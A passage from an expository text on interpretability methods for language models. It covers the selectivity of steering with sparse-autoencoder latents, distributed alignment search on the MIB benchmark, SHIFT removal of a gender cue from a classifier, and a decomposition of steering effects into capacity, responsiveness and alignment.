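A latent's disentanglement is 1 if it helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. Completeness is the same calculation for one concept across all latents. The SAEs had high disentanglement but low completeness, so most latents tracked one concept, while each concept was spread over several latents. For most of the SAEs, giving a probe more than about ten latents helped little.

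High disentanglement suggests that steering one of these latents should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best latent for each concept value to five times its highest training activation, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. A probe on the final layer measured the resulting change in the log-odds of every value. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ from steering the latent for value $i$, the selectivity of that latent is

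$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|} ,$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other three concepts. The table gives the average selectivity at two training correlations.

| SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

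These numbers look worse than they are, because the denominator adds up seven to nine side effects. A latent that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a score of 0.25, the average side effect is roughly half as large as the intended effect, and at 0.84 it is about a seventh as large. Even so, the side effects are much larger than the disentanglement scores suggest. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently make them larger.

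Mueller and colleagues then steered two latents at once. The joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the two single effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case. This result was nearly guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because they were trained on the final layer, where the probe's scores are a linear function of the activation. It is informative for the other SAEs, because they use activations from a middle layer, where additivity is not guaranteed.

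Two latents can have additive effects without either one selectively controlling a single concept. Suppose latent 1 raises science by 1 and positive sentiment by 0.5, while latent 2 raises science by 0.5 and positive sentiment by 1. Steering both raises each concept by 1.5, which is the sum of the separate effects. Researchers therefore can't establish that two mechanisms are separate by showing that their effects add up.

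The side effects may occur partly because the latents that detect a concept are often not the ones that control it in the output, as earlier research found. But when Mueller and colleagues chose latents by gradient instead, the effects grew and selectivity fell slightly. Some side effects may also be genuine consequences of the concept. Scientific prose often uses the passive, so a model that predicts scientific text may also predict passive verbs. One could check this by changing the domain in the text itself and seeing whether the other concepts shift by the same amounts. A significance test couldn't settle the question, because with enough sentences even a tiny side effect differs significantly from zero.

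### Searching for a variable with supervision

If researchers already know which variable they are looking for, they can train directions for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which found the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP, starts from an algorithm the network might be using. In column addition, for example, 17 + 25 produces a carry of 1 and 30 + 47 produces a carry of 0. If we replace the first carry with the second, the algorithm outputs 32 for 17 + 25 instead of 42.

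DAS looks for a part of the activation that behaves like the carry. It extends the patch along a single direction to $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the rows of $R$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{base}}) .$$

Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the patched network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the patched network and the algorithm agree.

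Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, to compare DAS with patching neurons, principal components, SAE latents and the whole activation. They trained a mask to select the best set of neurons, components or latents for each variable. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
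|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | 79 | 56 | 55 | 48 | 43 |
| Answer position, colour questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 57 | 65 | 56 | 49 |
| Answer position, science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Answer position, science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 57 | 50 | 51 | 48 | 49 |
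| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 52 | 47 | 41 | 35 |

On the city tasks, half of the prompts ask about the patched attribute and should get a new answer, while the rest should keep their old answer. Patching the whole activation changes every attribute, so it does poorly.

SAE latents beat neurons in only one of these rows, by one point. The comparison with DAS is uneven because only DAS used the labels to learn its directions, but neurons and latents went through the same selection procedure. The SAEs were general-purpose and had been trained by others, so the results are evidence against using these particular SAEs to locate known variables, and weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

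### How flexible a map may be

DAS uses a linear map, since it only rotates the activation and selects some of the resulting coordinates. MIB also accepts invertible nonlinear maps. Without further restrictions, however, a suitable map exists for almost any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network.

Suppose a network adds correctly but never computes a carry. We can define a map that turns each activation into two labels, the carry and the identity of the prompt. Ordinary prompts produce only matching labels, such as a carry of 1 with "17 + 25". No prompt produces a carry of 0 with "17 + 25", so we can assign that combination to any unused activation from which the network outputs 32. If we do this for every missing combination, the interchange accuracy is 100%, although the carry exists only in our map. The construction requires only that different prompts have different activations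 and that there are enough unused activations for each answer.

This proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find one that works on new prompts. The proof still makes high accuracy hard to interpret unless the map is simple. A claim that a network uses a certain algorithm therefore also depends on an assumption about how the network represents variables.

No method for finding the carry variable did better than chance on Gemma-2-2B, and results on Llama-3.1-8B were only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it nonlinearly. A nonlinear search might find one, but the more flexible the search, the weaker its success would be as evidence that the model has such a variable.

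DAS's successes are more informative because it can fail. But restricting it to a linear map isn't enough to rule out misleading successes, since DAS also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. Testing on new prompts guards against memorised answers, and repeating the search with random weights shows how much accuracy the search can produce by itself.

### Removing a spurious cue from a classifier

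SAE latents have a clearer advantage when nobody has labels for the variable of interest. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifiers therefore couldn't learn from the labels whether to predict profession or gender.

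The researchers used gradients to find the latents that contributed most to each classifier's decisions. They read examples of text on which each latent was active to judge whether the latent was relevant to the profession. For Pythia-70M, they judged 55 of 67 latents irrelevant, often because they responded to gendered language, and set them to zero. For Gemma-2-2B, they set 43 of 46 to zero. They then retrained the final step of each classifier on the same biased data.

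The table gives accuracies on a balanced test set of male and female professors and nurses. An accuracy of 50% for gender means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender. The worst group is whichever of the four the classifier gets right least often.

| Classifier | Profession (Pythia-70M / Gemma-2-2B) | Gender (Pythia-70M / Gemma-2-2B) | Worst group (Pythia-70M / Gemma-2-2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
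| Original | 61.9 / 67.7 | 87.4 / 81.9 | 24.4 / 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 / 67.3 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 24.4 / 18.0 |
| Chosen latents removed | 88.5 / 76.0 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
| Chosen latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 / 95.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 89.0 / 92.9 |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 41.5 / 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 95.0 | 49.4 / 50.6 | 91.9 / 93.1 |

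After retraining, both classifiers did almost as well as ones trained on balanced data. Neurons did much worse, even though the researchers chose them using balanced labels, which are unavailable to SHIFT. The neurons that carried gender also carried profession. This doesn't contradict MIB's result, because labels were available there to select whatever worked, while SHIFT relies on a person being able to recognise what a unit responds to.

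The experiment tests the removed latents as a group, so it doesn't show that each one represents gender. Random latents are also a weak control, since most latents are inactive on any given text and removing them has no effect. A stricter control would remove all 67 or all 46 latents before retraining. If that worked equally well, the human judgements would have added little. This is a real possibility for Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers kept only three latents.

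### What determines a direction's effect

Whether a direction changes the output also depends on the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability $q$ of the tokens associated with it. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, let $r$ be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Adding a small vector $v$ to the activation changes the logits by about $Jv$, and the softmax then changes $q$ by about

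$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}} ,$$

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation weight each token by its probability.

Capacity measures how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens, because $r$ contains only zeros and ones. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 but only 0.03 when $q$ is 0.001. Alignment shows whether the push favours the concept's tokens over the others.

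Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering with a concept's direction could suppress that concept. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

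Responsiveness depends on the choice of metric, however. If we measure the log-odds of the concept instead of its probability, the change is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv)}{q(1-q)} = \mathbb{E}_p[Jv \mid \text{concept tokens}] - \mathbb{E}_p[Jv \mid \text{other tokens}] ,$$

which doesn't shrink just because the concept is unlikely. A direction can therefore have a large effect on the log-odds of a concept that the model still almost never expresses. Probability is the better metric for predicting behaviour, and log-odds are better for comparing a direction's effect across prompts.

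Capacity was concentrated in few directions. Shafran and Geva summarise the sensitivities $\lambda_i$ in perpendicular directions by an effective number, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Its median was between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. The remaining directions can still matter collectively. For example, with ten sensitivities of 1 and a thousand of 0.01, the effective number is about 40, but the thousand weak directions account for half of the total sensitivity. The high-capacity directions also changed with the prompt, so a latent can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another.

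Directions that separate texts with and without a concept don't necessarily have high capacity. Compared with random directions, those found by subtracting average activations had 90% more capacity, but those found by linear probes had only 38% more. Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes only within the high-capacity directions. These probes steered the models 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes and detected the concepts only 3% less accurately.

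Their approach also makes the subspace illusion less likely, in which a direction combines an idle part that tracks the information with a dormant part that changes the output. Restricting the probe to high-capacity directions removes most of the idle part. The dormant part doesn't vary between prompts, so including it during training wouldn't help the probe detect the concept. But probes with a stronger effect on the intended concept may also have stronger effects on others, so, like SAE latents, they need to be tested on several concepts at once.
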